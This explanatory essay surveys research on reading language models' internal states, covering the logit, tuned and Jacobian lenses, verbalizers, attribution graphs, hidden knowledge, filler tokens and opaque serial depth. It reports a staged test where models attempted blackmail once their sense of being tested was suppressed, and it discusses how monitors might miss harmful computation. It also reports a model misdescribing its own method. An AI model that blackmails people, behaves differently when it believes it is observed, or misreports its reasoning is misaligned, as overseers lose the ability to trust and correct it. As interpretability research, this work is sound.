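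Invertibility requires only that different prompts produce different states, by however little, so the prompt may still be hard to read off from a state. A good hash function, which turns a file into a short code, also gives different codes for practically any two files, yet nobody can read the file from the code. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding in Llama-2-7B that simple probes fail to recover a name's tokens from the state at its last position. The tokens still affect the state, but no longer in a way that a linear probe can detect. The theorem also doesn't show that the model uses these differences.

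### What passes from one token to the next

If the tokens and parameters determine a model's internal states, the model might seem to retain nothing except its own words. Levy and colleagues call the token sequence the "sole carrier of information between cycles", where a cycle is one run of the model. In their whiteboard analogy, the person's memory resets after every word.

The writer known as janus seems to say the opposite in a 2025 post on X, *How information flows through transformers*. janus argues that later positions can read earlier internal states as well as earlier words, because attention reads keys and values that the model computed from those states. On this view, a language model can, in principle, access what it was computing a moment ago.

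A three-layer model shows how both can be right. Suppose it has processed "Time flies fast". In the diagram, A, B and C stand for the vectors at the three positions, and the arrows show one route from the embedding of "Time" to the scores for the next token.

```
                 "Time"      "flies"       "fast"

after layer 3      A3           B3           C3  →  scores for next token

↗
after layer 2      A2           B2           C2
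                          ↗
after layer 1      A1           B1           C1
                   ↑
embedding          A0           B0           C0
```

Layer 1 turns A0 into A1. At "flies", layer 2's attention reads a key and a value computed from A1, and the result becomes part of B2. At "fast", layer 3's attention reads a key and a value computed from B2, and the result becomes part of C3.

B2 might encode that "flies" is a verb here rather than a noun. C3 can use this even though it isn't written in any token. Janus is right that information can travel forward without being put into words. Models depend on this all the time, for instance when a later position uses a word that earlier layers have assembled from several tokens.

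Levy and colleagues are also right, in the sense that the route adds nothing to what the tokens and parameters already determine. Anyone who has both can recompute A1 and B2. Levy and colleagues note that the cache holds nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens. In the whiteboard analogy, the person rereads the board after each reset and has the same thoughts at each word as before. The board and the person's way of thinking are enough to recover those thoughts, even though they aren't written on the board.

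The disagreement is about what it means for tokens to "carry" information. Together with the model's parameters, the tokens determine the information, but the words don't express it, so someone who reads them without running the model may miss it entirely.

On this route, information moves up a layer whenever it moves to a later position, so B2 can affect C3, but not C1 or C2. B3 can't directly affect any later vector, because there is no fourth layer. The program chose "fast" from the scores B3 produced, and only that choice goes back to the bottom, as C0. The post *information flow in transformers* compares this to a computer program in which only some later operations can access a value computed earlier. A chain of steps longer than the number of layers has to pass through a token, which limits how much a model can compute without outputting one.

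Janus also stresses the number of routes. There are six ways to get from A0 to C3, depending on which positions the information passes through after layers 1 and 2. In general, the number of routes that lead m positions forward through n layers is the binomial coefficient C(m + n − 1, n − 1). This gives 6 for two positions and three layers, and more than 10³⁰ for 100 positions and 34 layers. But the number of routes doesn't measure how much information gets through, because all the routes share the same vectors, and each vector has a fixed size.

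### Changing the states but not the words

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether information in the cache can influence a model's answers when the tokens stay the same. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a short, fixed conversation. While the model built its cache for the first part, they added a vector for a concept, such as "love" or "programming", to its states in the middle layers. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

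With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a text explaining janus's argument and summarising earlier research on introspection in AI, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The words were identical with and without the injection, so the difference can only have come through the cached keys and values.

The injection barely changed answers to simple factual questions, but it shifted answers to some confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore be a more general disturbance. However, the model's late layers contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, which random noise wouldn't explain. The explanatory text affected models differently, and it made detection worse in Llama-3.3-70B.

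The experiment shows that the route exists and can change an answer, but not how much models normally use it to report on their own states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected concept may simply have persisted in the model, without the model detecting it as an intrusion.

The injection also shows that replaying the tokens doesn't recover the states if someone has interfered with the computation. A reader with only the tokens and the original parameters would recompute the states without the injected concept and find no reason for the "yes".

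Without interference, a model can still use its earlier states in ways that the words don't reveal. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some models can distinguish their own output from words a researcher inserted into their responses, by drawing on what they had been about to say. This requires no information beyond the tokens and parameters. If the states before a word strongly predicted "bread" but the next word is "aquarium", the model can use those states at later positions to detect the mismatch. An investigator who reruns the model on the same text can detect it too.

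## What do the middle layers show when they are read as words?

Rerunning a conversation gives an investigator thousands of numbers for every token at every layer, but doesn't explain what they mean. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts these numbers into a score for each possible next token. A lens does something similar for earlier layers by turning an intermediate state into a ranked list of tokens. The three best-known lenses all end with the model's own scoring step and differ in what they do to the state first.

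### The logit lens

The simplest lens does nothing first. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the writer known as nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which scores the state h after any layer as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

Nostalgebraist read the layers of a 48-layer version of GPT-2 as words. After "GPT-3, an aut", some layers favoured "oreceptor" and later ones favoured "oregressive", the correct continuation. The earliest layers often gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, but by the middle of the model the final top token was often among the leading candidates. Nostalgebraist warns that this method shows only part of what a state contains.

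The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. This is somewhat plausible because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and weight decay during training favours small changes. But nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, so the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold.

Suppose the four-word model from earlier has one layer left and its state is (−0.5, 1). The last layer rotates this vector a quarter-turn clockwise to (1, 0.5), the same final state as before, so "cat" is the top token. If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens scores the state before the rotation as 1.5 for "car", −0.25 for "dog" and −1 for "cat" and "the". It ranks "car" first, although "car" is joint last in the final scores.

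*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens fails on several models. On a passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. It also gave some tokens far too much probability on average. At most layers of that model, its average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. For comparison, the final predictions of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

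In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. This resembles the earlier result for Gemma-2-2B, where the input token stayed recognisable until about layer 17. But in GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that early states almost never looked like the input. So the lens may show either the input token or a guess at the next token, depending on the model and layer.

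### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to train a correction for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b before scoring it:

tuned lens(h) = W_U norm(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the scores match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the four-word example, training would set A to the quarter-turn, and the lens would give "cat". On real models, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and came closer to the correct next token. The Apple study used a tuned lens.

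The tuned lens is trained to treat each layer as a draft of the final prediction. Because it has learned to predict the answer, it may skip the steps that lead there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic criticise it on these grounds in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They also found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens once they removed b. Its advantage in those layers came from b, which is the same for every state.

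### The Jacobian lens

For their own method, Gurnee and colleagues instead ask which tokens the model would become more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text, if an internal state changed slightly.

Suppose we nudge one of the d numbers in the state at position t and see how much each number in the final state changes, both at t and at every later position t′. The ratio of each change to the nudge, for a very small nudge, is a partial derivative. Doing this for all d numbers gives a table with d rows and d columns for each pair of positions, called a Jacobian matrix. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

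J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t]

E stands for the average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. There is one J for each layer, and the lens applies it before the usual scoring step:

Jacobian lens(h) = W_U norm(Jh)

For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured changes in the second-to-last layer's output instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

Averaging over many texts separates a state's general effect on what a model says from its effect in one particular text. If a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, nudging the state in the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely. But most texts don't ask about legs, and in those the same nudge should mainly favour "spider" and related words, so the average should link that direction to "spider".

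The method assumes that large changes have the same kind of effect as tiny ones and that an average over ordinary texts applies to the text being examined, but neither assumption is exactly true of a real model.

The three lenses can give different words for the same states. Gurnee and colleagues compared them on a prompt that required the model to identify Mars first to reach the answer, "red". They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

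| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 38 | fragments such as "vah" | red | color |
| From about 58 | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |

They also assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. But through most of the layers, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, since they designed the lens to find something else.

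### Words that never reach the page

In one demonstration, when told to "Count to five and introspect deeply," Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. Meanwhile, the words read from its middle layers included "thoughts", "consciousness", "AI" and "claude", along with "halfway" and "done".

The words about introspection are weak evidence that the model was introspecting, because the prompt included an instruction to introspect. In other tests, mentioning a concept in the prompt usually brought it to the top of the lens's list at some point. "Halfway" and "done" are more informative, since they appear in neither the prompt nor the output and they track the model's progress.

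Another test used a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". The model had to copy the sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" across a range of layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying instead, the lens gave "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In both cases, the last few layers switched to "edly", the next token to be copied.

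The same switch occurs generally. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it gives words that often persist across several positions and need not match the next token. After that, it increasingly gives the token the model is about to produce.

These boundaries come mainly from statistics of the lens's output, so they could be artefacts of the method. One experiment gives independent evidence for the first boundary. The researchers filled the blank in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted mixture of the embeddings of two country names. As they changed the weights, the state in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

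### Swapping one concept for another

A word on a lens's list might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues edited the states. The lens assigns each token a direction in the space of states, so they could measure how much of a state lies along the directions for two concepts and exchange the two amounts. If the amounts are c₁ and c₂ and the directions are v₁ and v₂, the edited state is

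h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything else in the state stays the same.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the unstated step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The method also worked on a word the model had planned as a rhyme.

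The direction for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", and the swap would then change the answer directly. The researchers tested this by swapping at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

A single edit that replaced "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the edit's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. In most failures, the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, so the model may represent those concepts in some other way.

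Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the unspoken steps without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that implied the same concept. The lens's directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance in these representations. Yet swapping that part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the lens-readable part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6%.

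A similar experiment on naming things found an even larger gap, but that is less surprising, because the lens's directions are defined as those that make the model output certain words. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model's answer is not the concept the researchers swapped.

### Suppressing the concepts

The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, over a range of layers, to find out what the model can do without these representations. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking the answer.

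Suppressing these states across the widest range of layers reduced performance on two-step questions almost to zero. The model still classified the sentiment of texts, found answers in passages and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its scores for summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps partly replace the suppressed states.

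The results don't fully fit the description in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers. It says the model loses its "higher-order cognitive functions" but keeps abilities such as fluent speech and simple recall. However, the model also did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and it isn't obvious why translation should need higher-order thought when answering multiple-choice questions doesn't. The paper itself says that nobody can yet predict which tasks depend on these representations.

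More selective removals had more specific effects. In a staged scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an executive, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

### What the lens leaves out

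At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are active. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the states beyond what random directions would explain, so the lens misses most of what the model represents. The swaps show that variance doesn't measure importance, but the model also uses the part the lens misses.

The researchers tested the model on eight passages in languages such as Spanish. When they swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French", the model gave the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared on the lens's list in every case, but the model relied on that representation for only some of the tasks.

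Information can also affect the output without appearing on the list. The researchers gave the model 11 passages with lines of a regular length. When it continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept some track of their length. While it did so, the lens showed practically no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered correctly, and numbers did appear. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where it broke the lines.

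So a word's presence or absence on the list doesn't show whether the model is using the information. This matters for safety monitoring because, as Gurnee and colleagues warn, a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the states the lens can read.

They list other limits. The lens has only one direction per token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but not "prompt injection". Its output is a list without grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from one thought about how many legs spiders have or from three unrelated thoughts. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. The noise in early layers might mean that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails there.

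### Is there a right answer to check against?

An independent test of the Jacobian lens on two small versions of GPT-2 had poor results. On 60 prompts, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, a task that should have suited it better. The experimenter had averaged over only 30 texts to build the lens, but using 150 made little difference.

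The next-token result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens is bad at this task. The result for later tokens challenges their work more. However, neither test looked for unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The larger version tested has only about 355 million parameters, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the structure they found in Claude. The failure is a reason not to assume the lens works on every model, but it is weak evidence about the experiments on larger ones.

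The attempt also showed that a good score can be misleading. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces, which scored well because common tokens are often a good guess.

A more basic objection is that nobody has a list of correct words for an intermediate state, so when the lenses give "red", "color" and "vah" for the same state, we can't check which is right. Each lens depends on choices its designers made, such as the logit lens's assumption of fixed directions, the tuned lens's training target or the texts used to average the Jacobian. One could define a state's meaning as the word the model would produce if no more information arrived from other positions, but that is also a choice,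 and in real models such information does arrive.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) acknowledges that a question in its tests may seem to require a certain intermediate concept even if the model doesn't represent it. When the lens fails to find the concept, the lens may be at fault, or the model may have answered without using the concept.

Swapping directions partly tests whether their labels are right. If replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6, the "spider" direction plays roughly the part in the computation that its label suggests. But this supports only one label for one purpose. It doesn't show that the label captures everything the direction represents, or that the other words on the list are right.

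### Concepts longer than one token

Some of the limits are easier to fix. Gurnee and colleagues extended their approach with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. For each word, they collected passages that stop just before the word would appear and averaged the model's states at that point. They then adjusted each average to emphasize how it differed from the averages for other words. Where the Jacobian lens gave only "black", the template lens gave "blackmail". Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" in the model's states changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

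The template lens can't find anything missing from its list, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer. Gong and colleagues' alternative, Concept Lens, builds its list as it goes. One of their prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the model presumably has to think of a black hole first. The method works in three steps:

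1. An existing lens supplies possible first tokens, such as "black". The model sees the prompt and completes each one, producing candidates such as "black hole".
2. The model reads each candidate in a fixed text that tells it to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Its states during the sentence about Paris, minus their usual values, give a direction for the candidate.
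3. The method ranks the candidates by how closely their directions match the state under examination.

The researchers tested this on 2,400 prompts and five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The expected concept reached the top ten at some middle layer in 36.6% of cases on average when the Jacobian lens supplied the first tokens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The average was 54.5% with the R-lens, a later variant of the Jacobian lens by Blank, Bhatia and Nanda. Most failures happened because the right concept never became a candidate. When the researchers added it by hand, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases in every model.

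The model generates candidates with the prompt in its input, so it could produce "black hole" simply because the text describes one. Gong and colleagues therefore kept the candidates fixed and changed only the state. The ranking moved towards the concept that matched the new state. They also swapped concepts between pairs of prompts. With the Jacobian lens, the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one left it in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model. Random edits of similar size had this effect in less than 2% of trials.

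Such a list can reveal information that is missing from the visible text. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" highly for the consistent one.

### Describing a state in sentences

A reader given a list of concepts still has to guess how they fit together. Other methods use a language model, called a verbalizer, to describe a state in ordinary sentences. Patchscopes inserts the state into a new run of a model, with a prompt about it. Kaplan and colleagues used the same idea to recover a whole word from the state at its last token. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, inserts the states from every position in the text and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

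A verbalizer's fluent answer could come from the state or from what the verbalizer already knows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as naming a country's currency. They compared each method with a model given only the original text and the question.

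The text-only model did at least as well as LIT and Patchscopes. With Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only model answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, LIT 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral-8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that a method reveals anything about a model beyond the text the model received.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's states at layer 15. Another model, which saw only the reconstructed text, beat LIT's score from the same layer in three of the six categories, tied in one and scored lower in two. So a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the prompt from the states, as SIPIT does, and then answering the question on its own.

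To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the first on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and asked a verbalizer that had never seen those facts to describe the first model's internal states. When both the people and the possible answers were made up, LIT and Patchscopes got every question wrong. When the people had realistic names but shuffled attributes, the verbalizer's answers matched the usual associations with the names better than they matched the facts the first model had learned.

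In the reverse test, the verbalizer had the invented facts and the model didn't. LIT still gave those facts as answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although they couldn't have come from the model's states. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

The verbalizers may not be the only cause of the failures. In a related test, a simple probe trained directly on the states identified the invented attributes only 18% to 38% of the time, so the states may not have contained the facts in an accessible form. The experiments used only models with about eight billion parameters, but they still show that a plausible description of a state can reflect the verbalizer's knowledge instead of the knowledge of the model being described.

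Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, add a check that these methods lack. A verbalizer turns a state into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to reconstruct the state from the text. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate. The method needs no human-written examples of correct descriptions, and it can express relationships that a list of tokens can't.

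A good reconstruction shows that the text retains information about the state, but the text may still describe that state unfaithfully. Gurnee and colleagues point out that because the two models train together, the verbalizer can learn to include false details that the reconstructor has learned to use. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a harbour whenever a state represents doubt. The reconstructor could learn that "harbour" stands for doubt and rebuild the state accurately, while a human reader would think the model was processing something about ships.

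Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk in their "oracle lens" by training the reconstructor first and then freezing it, so that it couldn't adapt to the verbalizer. When Haiku 4.5 read about a dangerous dose of a painkiller, this lens produced the phrase "this dosage be toxic" before the model replied. But its descriptions accounted for only 31% of the variance in the states on average, even after the researchers rescaled the data, and they report that natural language autoencoders reconstruct states considerably better.

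Li and colleagues' main objection may also apply to natural language autoencoders, which they didn't test. A state depends entirely on the model's parameters and the text so far, so a description that only restated the prompt could let a capable reconstructor recover much of that state. A low reconstruction error would then show that the description covers the input well, but the reader still wouldn't know what the model had done with that input.

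## What does a model know or compute that its words do not show?

To learn what a model does with an internal state, researchers have to go beyond describing that state and follow the computation from one step to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

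The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. It has 30 million components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or sums that end in 5. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the active features contributed to one another and to the next token.

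The substitute only approximates the model, so a graph is a hypothesis about what Haiku does. The researchers tested these hypotheses by suppressing or boosting the relevant features in Haiku itself and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

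### Choosing the rhyme first

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph led back from "rabbit" to the line break after "grab it". At that point, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise the line, waiting until the end to look for a word that rhymed and made sense, which a program that produces one token at a time could do.

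Several interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku changed the words in the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", at one position at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it makes sense and leads up to its last word. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, since one of the successes shown ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit".

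The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have improvised the other poems, or the substitute model may lack the right features. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares planning across several language models and finds circuits similar to those in Haiku.

Someone who reads the couplet sees "rabbit" but can't tell when the model settled on it. "Habit", the other candidate, never appears at all.

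### Adding by two routes

Haiku can answer "36 + 59 =" immediately with 95. According to the graph, it does this by two routes at once:

- One route works with rough sizes. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The other works only with last digits. It looks up what happens when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

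Among the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their graph of this conversation showed the same features behind the answer as before. Part of the explanation is close to the truth, because Haiku does look up 6 + 9. But the graph shows no carrying, and the explanation omits the rough estimate.

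Researchers also tested the last-digit route on a less obvious addition problem. The "6 + 9" features are also active when Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with those for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the features supply the last digit.

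This is good evidence that the lookup features are labeled correctly. The claim that Haiku's explanation is wrong depends more on the graph, which could be missing a carrying step. Still, the two routes it shows are enough to produce the answer without one.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments made the right number more likely. Training did not require its explanation to match its method. Haiku may have no access to the method it used, so its explanation is not necessarily a lie.

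### Right answers that stay inside

In the addition case the model gave the right answer but a wrong explanation. Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though its internal states contain information that favours the right one.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was correct. The probes were most accurate on the states at the answer's own tokens, such as "Paris" in a longer sentence. The researchers then had the model answer each question many times and used the probe to pick one answer. This improved accuracy most on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. But a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on other kinds, so they had not found a general signal for truth.

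In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more exact by defining how well a model knows the answer to a question as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one gets the higher score. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to the answer's tokens, or internal, from a probe on the model's internal states. Suppose a question has two right answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs. If the probabilities rank the right answer higher in three pairs and the probe does so in all six, the model's external knowledge is 50% and its internal knowledge is 100%. The researchers call the difference hidden knowledge.

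The internal measure was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, across three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. For some questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list of answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

"Knowledge" here means recognising a correct answer, which is easier than recalling one. The probe also has an advantage over the model's own probabilities because it learned from examples labelled right and wrong.

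A successful probe shows only that a state contains information the probe can extract. Given the injectivity theorem, a powerful enough probe could recover the prompt from the state and work out the answer itself. Researchers prefer simple probes for this reason, but even a simple probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with right answers, such as how familiar a name is.

The model may also not use the information a probe finds. Showing that it does requires an intervention like the one on "rabbit". Neither probing result above includes such an intervention for the hidden answers, so the results don't show whether the model failed to use the information or had no way of using it.

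### Detecting a planted concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did intervene in the experiment described earlier, by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cached states. With the injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% for a plain question and 39.9% when the prompt included an explanatory text.

To get a vector for "cats", they compared the model's states on a prompt to talk about cats with its states on a prompt to talk about anything, and took the main direction of difference. They added this vector in layers 21 to 42, the middle third of the model.

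The injection left more trace inside the model than the weak response to the plain question suggests. With the logit lens, a preference for "yes" appeared around layer 48, several layers after the last injection. It peaked between about layers 58 and 62, where the lens gave "yes" a probability near 100%, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The logit lens can exaggerate probabilities, so this figure shouldn't be taken as the model's confidence. But the difference between runs with and without the injection was much larger around the peak than in the output.

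To identify the injected concept, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, in a different order each time, and looked, near the end of the network, at its score for each digit. With the best prompt, these scores identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, the scores carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept.

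The reason the explanatory text helped is less clear. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model distinguished runs with and without an injection 68% of the time with no extra text (chance is 50%) and 84% of the time with meaningless filler text. So with the vaguer question, the model didn't need an explanation of its own workings. The prompt's wording could also cause false alarms. With a poetic text in the prompt, the model gave "yes" a 47% probability in response to the direct question when there had been no injection, and an injection lowered that probability.

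Later stages of training may teach models to deny having internal states, and a direct question may trigger this denial. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis, but they cite supporting evidence from Macar and colleagues (2026), who removed directions associated with refusal from the internal states of Gemma3-27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

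Lederman and Mahowald (2026) object, as mentioned earlier, that the concept may persist without the model recognising it. One result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gives this some support, since the concept was easiest to identify under a prompt for which detection was no better than chance. If the concept persisted unrecognised, the model may have been honest in answering "no" when asked whether it detected anything. A reader who relied on that answer would still have been wrong about what the model's states contained.

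### Several steps before the first word

A hidden fact or plan could come from a single lookup, so finding one doesn't show how long a chain of reasoning a model can complete without writing anything down.

A model can reason in two steps without writing out the first. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the "capital" features, and suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Their graph of the model's computation also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasoned in two steps and used a memorised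 association at the same time. The Jacobian lens reveals similar unwritten steps in newer models.

Models find questions harder when they have to chain more facts together. Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that need two or more facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and made them answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, got 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

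These scores improved when the prompt contained extra tokens with no useful content. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose to 60% on two-step questions and 34% on three-step ones.

Counting can help a model answer a question about Tesla because each extra token gives the model another position at which to run all its layers, and later positions can use the results through attention. The tokens can be meaningless because the keys and values carry the information.

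In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With long lists, models that had to answer immediately did badly, but models that could first produce a row of dots did well. The problem suits this method because a model can check many combinations in parallel. The models learned to use the dots only with special training, which included examples with the checks written out in a form that could be done in parallel.

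That requirement suggested that ordinary models would not benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025) found that older models didn't, but some recent ones did without special training. On fairly easy competition mathematics, filler tokens modestly raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, from 45% to 51%. The filler contains no information about the problem, so a person reading it would learn nothing about the extra computation.

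### Measuring the longest hidden chain

Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but not many more steps in a row, because information can return to the first layer only as a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this fact to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computational path that doesn't pass through something interpretable, such as a written token.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a version that gives a number for any architecture. It breaks the computation into elementary operations that each combine two numbers into one, and counts how many must happen one after another. For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

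depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is the size of the internal state, n is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because additions can happen in parallel. Adding 2,560 numbers takes 2,559 additions, but only 12 rounds if each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs.

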